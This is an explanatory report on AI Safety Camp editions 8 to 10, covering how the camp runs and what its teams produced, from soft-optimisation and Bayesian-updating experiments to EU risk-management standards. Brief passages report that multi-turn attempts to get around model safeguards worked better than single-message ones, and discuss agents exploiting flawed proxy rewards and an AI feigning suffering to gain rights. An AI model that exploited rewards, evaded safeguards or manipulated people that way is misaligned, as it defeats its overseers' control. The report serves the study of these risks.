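# What AI Safety Camp's teams produced in editions 8 to 10

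## The camp, its editions 8 to 10 and the posts that report them

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is an online, part-time programme in which teams of volunteers spend about three months on a project meant to reduce risks from advanced AI. "AI safety" covers research, policy work and campaigning against those risks, which many people in the field think include human extinction. Many participants are new to the field, and the camp lets them try the work alongside a degree or a job. The camp dates from about 2018, and each yearly run is called an edition. The fourth edition moved online when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and editions 8, 9 and 10, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, were online from the start. *AI Safety Camp 11* announces another edition for January to April 2026.

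By spring 2024 Remmelt Ellen had organised eight earlier editions. Linda Linsefors, who has a PhD in physics and started the camp, had been part of three of them. Robert Kralisch, an independent researcher on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), led a team in edition 8 and joined the organisers for edition 10. In their *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, they defined the camp's purpose broadly, saying that future AIs should be "either reasonably safe or not built at all". Ellen argues that nobody can control artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can act and learn on its own across most domains, well enough to keep it safe. From edition 9 on, Ellen looked after a separate stream of Stop/Pause AI projects, which aim to halt or slow AI development.

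In the call for edition 8, *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*, the camp's organisers asked for people from fields such as cybersecurity and cognitive science, and said some projects needed no background in AI safety, mathematics or machine learning. They particularly try to recruit people outside London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field works.

### How the research-lead format works

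A research lead proposes each project, picks the team and works on the project with them. Research leads for edition 10 needed some research experience, such as a year of a PhD, an internship at an AI safety organisation, or an earlier programme like the camp itself or MATS (a selective, full-time training programme with established mentors). Applicants could propose someone else's idea as long as they understood it and cited its source.

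In AI Safety Camp's proposal template, applicants set out a theory of change, meaning the steps by which the project would reduce risk, and the assumptions about AI and society that those steps depend on. They describe the work plan, a backup plan, and the most and least ambitious versions of the project. They also name the output, such as a paper, forum post, code or web tool, and list any ways the project could make the world worse. Teams normally have three to five people, including the lead.

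The organisers put most of their effort into this stage. Everyone who applied on time for edition 10 was due at least one call with an organiser. The organiser whose ideas were closest to the proposal helped rework it, with comments from former research leads. Linsefors has called this individual feedback the biggest bottleneck in the system. The organisers based their decision only on the reworked proposal. They asked whether the theory of change held together, whether a remote team could carry out the plan in three months, what harm might follow, and whether the lead had the skill and time to complete it. They ruled out projects they expected to advance AI capabilities more than safety.

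AI Safety Camp deliberately sets a fairly low bar for accepting projects. When raising money for edition 11, the organisers said they may accept projects they do not see as a priority themselves, if the theory of change makes sense under plausible assumptions. For edition 9, they rejected a third of the Stop/Pause proposals and a fifth of the others, according to their *Funding case AI Safety Camp*. They were working unpaid that year and admitted they had to settle for a good-enough selection.

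Next the organisers publish the accepted proposals and open team applications. People apply to particular projects, and each research lead reads the applications, interviews the promising candidates and chooses among them. The organisers prefer this because team applications used to take more of their time than any other part of the camp, and because their reviewers often could not tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed specific skills. For edition 10, people could apply to as many projects as they liked but join only one. In the past, people who joined two usually ran out of time and dropped one.

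The dates for editions 9 and 10, as the organisers announced them in advance, were these:

| Step | Edition 9 | Edition 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Research leads apply by | 6 October 2023 | 22 September 2024 |
| Reworked proposals due | 3 November | 20 October |
| Project list goes public | 10 November | 25 October |
| Applications to join teams close | 1 December | 17 November |
| Research leads choose teams by | 22 December | 22 December |
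| Opening weekend | 13–14 January 2024 | 11–12 January 2025 |
| Closing presentations | 25–28 April 2024 | 26–27 April 2025 |

Between the opening weekend and the closing presentations, teams meet weekly and otherwise set their own hours. The organisers asked for at least ten hours a week in editions 8 and 10 but only five in edition 9, though a research lead could favour applicants who had more time. In editions 8 and 9 each team had a coordinator, sometimes the research lead, who scheduled meetings and checked on tasks. The organisers mostly step back once the research begins, and for edition 9 they told prospective leads that they would have full control of the project. Some teams keep working together after the closing weekend.

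### The three editions and their posts

The organisers reported each edition on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety field publishes informal work. For edition 8, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Uustalu, 2023) collected the teams' own summaries (Ellen posts as "Remmelt"). For edition 9, Linsefors wrote a short closing notice. For edition 10, the organisers again collected summaries in *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, dated 5 September 2025 in the *AI Safety Camp* index on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong.

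| | Edition 8 | Edition 9 | Edition 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 4 March – 18 June 2023 | 13 January – 28 April 2024 | 11 January – 27 April 2025 |
| Organisers | Ellen, Linsefors and a third member of staff | Ellen and Linsefors | Ellen, Linsefors and Kralisch |
| Projects | 14 teams | 29 advertised, 26 or 27 under way | 32 advertised, 27 in the results post |
| Applications | 219 | 222 | 405 |
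| Participants | 64 people named in 12 summaries | 159 | about 170 people named in 27 summaries |
| Results post | Remmelt and colleagues, 9 September 2023 | Linsefors's closing notice, 2024 | *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, 5 September 2025 |

The published figures for edition 9 differ. The organisers opened applications for 29 projects, and an earlier post of theirs gave 130 people on 26 projects. In the closing notice, Linsefors counted 159 participants and two staff, the most participants and the fewest staff of any edition so far. The organisers later described edition 10's 405 applications as a rise of 65% and its 32 projects as a rise of 19%. If they were comparing with edition 9, it would have had about 245 applications and 27 projects, but their own funding case gave 222 applications. Late applications and late joiners could explain all of these differences. The 159 is probably the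 best figure for participants, since Linsefors gave it last, though it doesn't show how many were still active in April.

Either way, edition 9 was much larger than earlier editions. The first eight editions together had 251 participants in 74 teams, and two unpaid organisers took on well over half that many participants in a single winter. It would be hard for two people to follow the work of more than two dozen teams, which may have limited how much the organisers knew about the results they announced.

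The 405 for edition 10 counts applications, so it shows demand for places, and comparing it with the 159 would wrongly suggest that the camp more than doubled in size. The names in the edition 10 post suggest that the camp grew only slightly. They also show that some research leads followed the advice on team size loosely, with teams ranging from two people to 23.

### What the posts contain

The edition 8 and edition 10 posts have much the same format. Each entry lists the team, gives a summary of between one sentence and about a page, and in most cases links to a paper, post, draft or set of slides. In the edition 10 post, the organisers grouped the entries by subject and explained that the first name on a team is usually the research lead. Exceptions include Ellen, who led a team but is listed third, and Pooja Khatri, who proposed a project on legal rights for AI systems but is listed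 last.

Linsefors's notice for edition 9 has no project summaries. She declared the camp a success, "as usual", in a couple of sentences and used most of the rest to recruit for edition 10. She linked to a results page on the camp's website, which has summaries, outputs, recordings of the closing presentations and contact details for the teams. The notice is therefore evidence of edition 9's size and staffing but little else. Anything on what the teams found has to come from the results page or, better, from the papers and posts themselves.

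Nearly all of this comes from the teams' descriptions of their own work, and the posts contain no grades or reviews that would let a reader tell a strong result from a weak one. The organisers had examined the proposals, but a good proposal doesn't guarantee a good result three months later. Some of the organisers were also reporting on their own projects. In edition 8, Linsefors led a literature review on the neuroscience of human values, and Ellen led an inquiry into whether AGI is controllable. Ellen led work on that subject again in edition 10. The posts name them as leads, so readers can see the conflict of interest.

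The organisers also had reasons to show the camp in a good light. Remmelt and colleagues opened and closed the edition 8 post by inviting proposals for new projects and asking for money for organisers who had frozen their own salaries. In edition 10 they introduced the summaries by writing that projects had led to published papers, community resources, grants and full-time jobs. In an earlier version of that introduction, they wrote that "a number" of projects had led to these outcomes. Neither version gives a count, so a reader who wants one must go through the entries.

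Even so, the summaries are often franker than one might expect. An edition 10 team wrote that some of its experiments were inconclusive and that it got stuck on another part of the work. An edition 8 team reported finding fundamental problems in its research lead's proposal. I expect few teams would invent failures, so these admissions deserve more trust than the general enthusiasm around them.

The edition 8 summary for Cyborgism, a project on using language models to extend human thinking, is the weakest evidence of these texts. According to a note at its end, most of it was written by GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time. Readers can check its list of six sub-projects against the tools and posts the team released, but its praise for participants who "went above and beyond" has no value as evidence.

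The summaries also go out of date. The edition 8 teams wrote theirs at the end of the camp in June 2023, and the organisers posted them in September, when one still listed an overview as due in July. If a summary describes a paper as submitted or a report as nearly finished, that was its status when the team wrote the summary.

### Projects without a summary

Remmelt and colleagues wrote that fourteen teams formed in edition 8 and that every team presented at the closing weekend, but their post has only twelve summaries. Other copies of the post, including a mirror that credits Remmelt (2023) alone, have the same twelve, so the gap is not due to one damaged copy. Comparing the post with the call for applications shows that the two missing projects are Understanding Search in Transformers, led by Michael Ivanitskiy, and Inducing Human-Like Biases in Moral Reasoning LMs, led by Bogdan-Ionut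 Cirstea.

The first of these teams certainly did some work. *Maze Solving Transformer Models*, written by a participant, describes training transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to solve two-dimensional mazes and examining how the trained networks searched for a path. It also links to a LessWrong post from the project. So a project without a summary in edition 8 did not necessarily fail, and a count of results based on the organisers' post alone would be too low.

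Edition 10 has a larger gap, and a messier one. The organisers advertised 32 projects and the results post has 27 entries, but the difference is not simply five lost projects. Six advertised projects have no entry:

- a communication and lobbying strategy for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI systems
- new tests for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear
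- a study of how much more capable current models become with better prompting and supporting software
- a method to stop AI agents from learning from harmful rewards
- a training signal based on an information market
- a simulation in which agents build simple causal models that people can read

One entry, on using the internal workings of language models to detect deception, matches no project on the advertised list. The organisers drew up that list before anyone had applied to join a team, so some of the six may never have recruited one. Others may have broken up, or finished without sending in a summary. The edition 8 case is a reason not to assume the worst, but if teams that break up tend not to write summaries, the post will make the edition look more productive than it was. The two projects that still lacked a research lead when applications opened, both in the Stop/Pause stream,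 did go ahead and have entries.

Several teams also changed course between the proposal and the summary. Sohaib Imran proposed to study whether descriptions of flaws in a model's training reward teach the model to exploit them, but the team measured how consistently language models update their beliefs on new evidence. Lukasz Bartoszcze's entry is still titled Evaluating LLM Safety in a Multilingual World, but its summary describes a survey on how to read and edit the concepts inside a model. Such changes are normal in research, but they make the advertised list a poor guide to what the teams produced.

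## Experiments on language models and learning agents

The camp's experiments are easier to judge than its other projects because some teams published papers with their methods, numbers and code, though others left only a paragraph and a recorded talk. Most of the experiments concern language models, so even the edition 10 results describe models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. Edition 9 also had projects on the inner workings of models, but the organisers' closing notice includes no findings from them.

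### Soft optimisation, from theory to a first test

Developers usually train an AI agent on a reward that only approximates what they want. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, which has no reason to avoid causing a crash (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The harder an agent optimises this approximate reward, or proxy, the more likely it is to find cases where the proxy is badly wrong. Researchers call this Goodhart's law. Soft optimisation means any method that deliberately limits how hard the agent pursues the proxy.

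Taylor's method is quantilization. The designer starts from a reference policy, a way of acting that is mostly harmless, such as imitating people. The agent ranks its options by proxy score, keeps the top fraction, and picks among those at random with the reference policy's relative probabilities. If there are 100 equally likely actions and the agent keeps the top 10%, each remaining action's probability rises from 1% to 10%, so no action becomes more than ten times more likely. If the proxy scores a disastrous action highest, this agent takes it one time in ten, whereas a maximiser would always take it.

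An agent that keeps the top fraction q causes at most 1/q times the expected harm of the reference policy, however wrong the proxy is. Taylor also proved that if the designer knows only that the reference policy's expected harm is bounded, no other method can get more proxy reward under the same worst-case limit. The guarantee weakens when the agent quantilizes many decisions separately. If it keeps the top 10% each time, a particular series of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy.

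Developers more often use KL regularisation, which trains the agent to maximise:

*expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy*

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the agent has moved from the reference policy. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between each action's new and old probabilities, weighted by how likely the agent now is to take that action. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most systems that train language models on human judgments still used a KL penalty in 2026.

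Suppose the proxy gives 99 of the same 100 actions a score of 0 and mistakenly gives the disastrous one a 10, and β is 1. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each old probability by e^(score/β) and rescales, which raises the probability of the disastrous action from 1% to about 99.6%. Raising β to 10 lowers it to under 3%, but the designer must know roughly how large the proxy's errors can get to choose that value. The quantilizer's limit of 10%, by contrast, holds for an error of any size.

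Newer work supports the worry about KL penalties. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports that they don't solve the problem when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not especially rare. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found such a penalty unreliable for advanced agents when the reference policy is a predictive model, as it is for today's language models. Predictive models tend not to rule out simple behaviours, so an agent can adopt a simple, unwanted one with little penalty. In the 2024 version of the paper, they confirmed this with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art, and called the result "not catastrophic, but it is bad". Quantilization has a related weakness, because its guarantee is useful only if the reference policy rarely does harm.

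Jeremy Gillen, who led the edition 8 team, had argued in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that an agent should know how reliable its goal is and limit its optimisation accordingly. The team set out to develop variants of quantilization based on this idea. Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023) admitted in *AISC team report* that they spent most of their time on the philosophy of agents and on toy examples.

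Their main argument starts with a proxy that scores every action correctly on average. Even so, the action with the highest score has probably benefited from a lucky error, so its true value tends to be lower than its score. An agent with ideal beliefs about those errors would allow for this and choose the action with the highest expected true value, given the scores. In one toy example, the size of the error varies at random between actions. A moderately high score then suggests a high true value, but an extreme score mostly indicates a large error, so the expected true value falls back towards the average.

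An agent with such beliefs would not need soft optimisation. But designers can't specify the starting beliefs perfectly, and the calculations are often infeasible. If the agent maximises on flawed beliefs, those beliefs become a new proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to them too. This is a reasonable argument for trying soft optimisation, though it doesn't show that quantilization would work. *AISC team report* also reformulates quantilization for continuous spaces and leaves the experiments to future work.

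This report later came up in an argument over whether to fund the camp. Thomas Kwa, who also criticised the camp for publishing few papers, rated the team's work a bit below a post on Goodhart's law that Kwa had co-written and the team had cited. Kwa considered that post not quite good enough to publish. It had taken nine person-weeks, while Kwa estimated that the team had spent 24, assuming four people working half-time for 12 weeks, plus some of Gillen's time.

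A team member replied that 12 to 15 person-weeks was more likely, and that the members were beginners who spent much of the time learning. This estimate is more plausible, because the team had five participants besides Gillen, and at the ten hours a week this member reported, their 12 weeks of work come to 15 full-time person-weeks. That is still longer than Kwa's post took. Kwa had no training in probability or statistics either, but admitted to some luck in finding a topic that didn't need it.

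Benjamin Kolb, one of the five, returned to lead an edition 10 project that ran the missing experiments. Kolb's proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, credited the edition 8 project as its inspiration. The agent should behave as the reference policy does when that policy's total reward passes a chosen threshold. In practice, this means smoothly capping the reward at the threshold and then running soft Q-learning, an existing algorithm. Once the agent reaches the cap, a higher proxy score adds almost nothing to its reward, so it has little incentive to exploit the proxy's errors.

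Kolb noted that when an environment involves chance, an agent that assumes its reward will pass the threshold also assumes good luck, so it may take bad gambles. Soft Q-learning has a correction that would prevent this risk-seeking, but Kolb thought a full solution for quantilization would take more work.

The team compared its variants with a KL-regularised baseline on a classical task with many steps and in language-model training where the model gives a single response and receives a reward. Quantilization did better in both. The result fits the theory, but the evidence is thin. The team's summary gives no scores and names neither the task nor the language model. The team's only listed output is a short talk, although Kolb had hoped for a paper and published code. The team also had trouble finding tasks with a suitable reference policy, and settled on one classical task and one language-model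 task. A badly chosen β can by itself make a KL baseline look bad, so readers would need to see how the team tuned β before relying on the comparison.

### Whether models' answers match their explanations

Jacob Pfau's edition 8 team studied questions with several correct answers. They wanted to know whether a language model that prefers one answer will give the matching explanation when asked for it separately. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) tested this with number sequences in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*. For example, the sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under the rule 4x + 3, but with 15 under a rule that combines the binary digits of 3x and 3.

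The team asked each model for the next number in a sequence and, in a separate prompt, for the rule as a short Python function. It counted the two answers as consistent if the rule produced the whole sequence, including the model's next number. Each prompt listed the possible rules and gave eight worked examples. The models always gave their most likely output, which makes consistency easier.

| Model | Consistent pairs | Expected from random choice |
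|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% |

The last column shows how often the pairs would match if each model kept its accuracy but chose among the valid answers at random. The gap between this baseline and the observed rate is large, and it remained after several changes to the test. The share of consistent answers barely changed even when the team told models to choose randomly between rules that fit.

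The models often assessed their own consistency incorrectly. The two weaker ones tended to call their answers consistent when they weren't, while GPT-4 underestimated its consistency. Users therefore couldn't rely on asking a model whether its explanation matched its answer. The team also examined the probabilities that text-davinci-003 gave to other answers. It almost always ranked the other correct numbers above the incorrect ones, but in a multiple-choice version with rules, it did so at most 30% of the time.

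A model that defaults to the same rule each time will give matching answers even without access to its own reasoning, so these results don't show that the models had this access. The team discussed this problem in its summary and was unsure whether to welcome the trend. Greater consistency might make explanations more truthful, or it might be a sign of growing self-knowledge, which the team thought could be undesirable. All three models date from 2022 or 2023. Work from 2025 found a similar trend on other tests, where larger models broke fewer rules of logic and probability and had more coherent preferences.

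### How consistently models update their beliefs

In edition 10, Sohaib Imran's team studied how models respond to new evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the correct change in belief: the odds between two possibilities should change in proportion to how much likelier the evidence is under one than under the other. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, a paper at an ICML workshop, turned this into a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC). For two possibilities c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, it compares two quantities:

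*expected update = log( P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) )*

*observed update = log( P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ) − log( P(c₁) / P(c₂) )*

In one of the team's examples, a model estimates whether a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, before and after the speaker expresses a preference for social observers. Suppose the model first gives Austen 40% and Shakespeare 60%, and treats the new remark as four times as likely to come from someone who prefers Austen. The expected update is log 4, or about 1.39, which should raise Austen to 73%. If the model only goes to 57%, its odds have doubled, so the observed update is log 2, or about 0.69, which is in the right direction but half the expected size.

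The BCC is the correlation between expected and observed updates over many such cases. It uses the probabilities the model itself assigns to the evidence, so a model that is wrong about Austen's readers could still score well. A model that always made half the expected update would get a perfect 1, so the team also reported the gradient, which is the typical size of the observed update relative to the expected one and should also be 1.

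The team used GPT-4o to generate possibilities, evidence and conversation histories in ten categories, giving 6,460 cases. It then measured the probabilities that models from five families assigned to the relevant words. The figures below compare a smaller and a larger model from each family. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Updates in the right direction |
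|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

Across all the models, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. It also rose with scores on four of six common benchmarks. The trends for the other two benchmarks and for longer training were not statistically significant. Size is not the only factor, since the Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters had a BCC close to that of the Pythia model with 12 billion. Even the best model in the table updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time, and every model updated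 too little. The team doesn't know why, but suspects it is because the evidence sentences were much less probable than the short answers.

An earlier study from 2023 found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suggest that it measured the size of errors, which can penalise a model for making more confident predictions. If so, whether larger models are "more Bayesian" depends partly on the measure. The team tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters, without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the trend may not hold for the systems people use.

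It is also unclear whether the probability of a phrase amounts to a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that even if language models have beliefs, nobody has a clear account of how strongly they hold them, and that norms for degrees of belief make no sense without one. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that word probabilities may not track the beliefs that guide a model's actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the BCC to models playing games, separately for the beliefs a model states and those the researchers read from its internal activity. Its subtitle refers to "broken links" between observations, beliefs and actions, which is a reason not to predict a model's actions from its BCC alone.

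### Partial, preliminary and null results

Several edition 10 teams studied what happens inside models. Alice Rigg's team examined whether a model plans, by choosing a later word first and then the words that lead to it, or improvises one word at a time. The team built a partly automated method to tell the two apart and applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024, on short programming tasks. The model often improvised, even on tasks where earlier research had found planning in other models. Training it to follow instructions refined and narrowed the planning it already did.

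Sonakshi Chauhan's team also found large differences between models. It intervened on the internal activity at punctuation marks and found that GPT-2 relied on them heavily in several layers, a DeepSeek model in only one, and Gemma in none. GPT-2, released in 2019, is often used in experiments because it is small, but this result and the one on planning suggest that findings from a single model may not hold for others. When the team wrote its summary, it had submitted its paper to AAAI, a large AI conference.

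Rigg's team had less success with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. The autoencoders never reproduce that activity perfectly, and the team wanted to know what the leftover error contains. On a grammar task, removing the error destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a narrow group of features in the later-middle layers brought it back. The error may hold half-finished features spread over several layers. The team tried to check this with a related tool but got stuck while training it. The team also used simple classifiers to test whether the error contains logical combinations of simpler features, but the results were inconclusive. A member of Kola Ayonrinde's team built artificial data to test when sparse autoencoders recover the true features, but the summary gives no result.

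The largest team, 23 people under Valentin Slepukhin, studied transformers that predict the next number in a series or infer the equation behind it. The team expected these models to be easier to understand than language models because the task has an exact mathematical form. It built several tools and saw a pattern that resembled the usual way of estimating a rate of change from successive values. The team called this result preliminary and planned to validate it.

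Claire Short's team compared recordings of brain activity with the internal activity of GPT-2 during language tasks and found small correlations, which it said needed more experiments. Brains and models could both be responding to something as simple as word length, so the evidence is far from supporting the hope, expressed in the summary, of steering models directly from brain signals.

Two teams tested whether language models could do science. In 2023, Eleni Angelou's edition 8 team found that GPT-4 often made things up. Asking it to criticise its own answers removed some obvious mistakes, but the team couldn't tell whether this made the model seek the truth or just sound more convincing. In early 2025, an edition 10 team led by Egg Syntax tested leading models on small invented worlds with randomly chosen laws, so the models couldn't recall the answers from training. The models could form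 and test hypotheses, though not reliably. Neither result is a good guide to what models can do in late 2026.

Diogo Cruz's team reported that attempts to get around models' safeguards worked better over several messages than in one.

Some conclusions went well beyond the experiments. Masaharu Mizumoto's team surveyed people about moral dilemmas and found strong agreement about which choices were virtuous. It also found that language models generally judged cheating by AI systems more harshly when asked about virtue than when asked about moral correctness. The team concluded from these results that virtue would be a more effective basis for safe AI, but it hadn't yet trained the prototype that could test the idea. Roland Pihlakas's team was more careful about a simulation in which two people had identical values and an equal chance of help from an AI assistant, but one stabilised and the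 other collapsed. The team thought early luck might have lasting effects, but said it needed more trials.

Just before edition 8, Paul Bricman had tried to make a language model more rational by rewarding it for winning debates against itself. The side whose statements best supported one another won. His team at the camp tested this method with its own benchmarks and read philosophical work on knowledge and justification. It asked whether debate was a good stand-in for seeking the truth, whether coherence should decide the winner, and what it means for one statement to support another. The team found fundamental problems with the proposal. False statements can also support one another, so a model trained this way could become better at defending a consistent story without becoming more accurate.

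## Theory, policy texts, campaigns and tools

Unlike the experiments, many of the camp's other projects succeed only if other people act on them: a committee adopts a text, a researcher builds on a theory, or a campaign changes what people do. That rarely happens within three months, so the best evidence of success comes from later years. There is more of this later evidence for Koen Holtman's edition 8 team, which wrote text for European safety standards, than for any other team.

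### From a volunteer team to EU standards

The EU AI Act requires companies to manage the risks of "high-risk" AI systems, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) explain the process in *Standard Setting*, which Holtman and Emborg updated in 2025. If a company follows an officially approved standard, authorities and courts presume that it has met the matching legal requirement. Companies may instead interpret the law themselves, but then they lose this presumption. For example, the Act requires the risk that remains after all precautions to be "acceptable". A standard could specify who decides whether it is, and list the risks a competent developer should know about.

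The committee JTC21 drafts these standards for CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. National standards bodies send technical experts to the committee, and CEN and CENELEC don't pay them. Holtman and some of the team's outside collaborators were already active committee members, so they could propose the team's text themselves.

Holtman and seven participants used findings from the academic literature to draft passages in the format of a standard. According to AI Safety Camp's edition 8 summaries, most passages covered how to analyse and manage the risks of general-purpose AI, models that can do many different tasks. The team kept the text within the legal scope of the Act but chose material that could also reduce the risk of human extinction. It coordinated with similar work around NIST, the US standards agency, and planned a second phase of writing until the end of 2023.

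The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) provides outside evidence that this approach reached the committee. It describes JTC21's plans for a risk management standard. The working group wanted an annex, provisionally called "Risk Catalogue", listing sources of risk, the harm they could cause and possible countermeasures. Holtman had written a style guide to help newcomers contribute to it. Committee members could share the guide with outsiders and submit what they wrote, much as the camp team had worked. Holtman's collaborators were one source among several. The group also used a library of AI threats by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá and expected to borrow from existing international standards.

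By then the project had become an organisation, the AI Standards Lab, which describes the camp project as its pilot. Around the end of 2023 it was raising money and advertising for two or three full-time analysts, at $25 to $35 an hour, to write contributions for JTC21. It planned to convert parts of a risk management guide from the University of California, Berkeley. The guide's lead author, Anthony Barrett, had been an outside collaborator of the edition 8 team. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) have since published a newer version, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Two participants, Ariel Gil and Chin Ze Shen, stayed on with Holtman. Chin had spent over a decade as a reservoir engineer in oil and gas, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Chin Ze Shen*.

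*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) shows the lab's method most clearly. It is a long catalogue in which each entry describes one source of risk or one countermeasure in the style of a dictionary. One countermeasure is to document how a developer collected, labelled and maintained its training data. Other entries cover deception by AI agents, cyberattacks and flawed tests. The catalogue leaves the people writing the rules to decide when a developer should use each measure. The lab marks some measures as "experimental" because researchers don't yet know their drawbacks well.

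The lab also put the catalogue's text in the public domain, so a committee can paste it into a standard without asking permission or giving credit. This makes the text more useful but the lab's influence harder to trace.

The lab will have succeeded if the final standards contain its material and are stricter or clearer because of it. In a January 2025 testimonial for AI Safety Camp's fundraiser, Gil claimed that without the project, EU standards "currently close to completion would be a lot weaker". Gil knew the work firsthand, but was also praising their own employer in an appeal for money. The standards were also further from completion than Gil suggested. JTC21 missed its April 2025 deadline, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft most relevant to the lab's work, went out for comment only in May 2026. Germany's public consultation on it ran until 11 November, according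 to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

Outsiders can't easily check Gil's claim, because committee members may not reveal working drafts or discussions. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, has taken up the wider transparency problem in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Some of the lab's text may also fit these standards poorly, because the first batch covers high-risk systems, while a separate code of practice covers general-purpose models, the team's main subject. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote for both kinds of document and note that some of their entries also apply to narrower systems.

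If the lab's text is in the drafts, it has a good chance of staying in the final standards. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on AI standards that get a positive result at the comment stage and leave the comments for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

The lab has also moved into broader research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* has 29 authors, including four from the lab, three of whom were on the original camp team. In it, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list what remains unsolved at each stage of risk management. They point out that most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose models, and that new safety practices often fit badly with established risk management. Several of the other contributors work at universities such as Oxford, MIT and Stanford. Established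 researchers evidently find the lab's members worth working with, though this doesn't prove that the lab changed any law.

### Policy ideas without a route to a decision

The other policy teams had no equivalent of Holtman's seat on a committee. In edition 10, Joep Meindertsma and six others worked on Building the Pause Button, a proposal for compute governance, or controlling AI through the computing power needed to build it. They studied the supply chains behind AI training to find where someone could intervene to stop dangerous development. Such a plan works only if some stage of the chain is easy to monitor and hard for developers to avoid. The team's one-sentence description in AI Safety Camp's edition 10 summaries doesn't mention any such stage or any government that has shown interest.

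Marcel Mir's team developed a course on legal gaps in organisations' use of AI in high-stakes sectors. The course proposes ways to decide who is liable when something goes wrong, on the premise that clear liability discourages reckless use. The team hoped to reach lawyers, researchers and policymakers, but reported no students or users at the time.

Pooja Khatri's team asked whether giving AI systems some legal rights could make people safer. If an AI could expect fair treatment or payment, the argument goes, it might gain more from small trades with people than from working against them. The team treated protection from harm and rights such as compensation separately, and considered signs of goal-directed behaviour and situational awareness as conditions for granting either. It suggested starting with ethical codes and voluntary standards. The team also noted that rights might reward manipulation,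 since an AI could benefit from appearing to suffer. A greater difficulty is that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous may have no reason to keep its side of the bargain, even if it has legal rights.

### Theory and reviews

Abram Demski's edition 10 project, Understanding Trust, came closest to ordinary academic training. Demski lectured on their research agenda most weeks and met each of the four participants separately. The participants helped revise Demski's paper on the approach, and two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, contributed enough to become co-authors. Hsia and a third participant, Roman Malov, were still meeting with Demski when the team wrote its summary.

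This is good evidence that newcomers can contribute to difficult theory when an experienced researcher gives them time every week. It is weaker evidence about the theory itself, which Demski had largely worked out already. The team recorded the lectures and planned to put them on YouTube, but had edited only some by then.

Linda Linsefors's edition 8 team reviewed how brains represent values. Linsefors argued that developers want AI to pursue human values, so it may help to know what those values are in the brain. Linsefors also argued that most people care about others and nobody knows how to build an AI that does, so the brain's solution might be worth copying. The team sorted studies by level, from mechanisms within the brain up to social networks, and expected to finish a report within a few months.

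That report doesn't seem to have appeared. The *AI Safety Camp* index, which covers posts up to late 2025, includes only a side project, an essay by Mateusz Bagiński on the difference between wanting something and liking it. The essay came out at the end of August 2023, about a month later than planned. A review is harder to finish than a one-person essay after a team has disbanded, because someone has to combine everyone's reading.

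En Qi Teo's edition 8 team studied a problem with algorithms that infer what people want from their choices. People often keep a preset option, such as a suggested tip, without much thought, and an algorithm may mistake this for a real preference. The team proposed a model that gives less weight to default choices and suggested ways to estimate how carefully someone had considered a choice. The team's summary does not include an experiment to test these ideas.

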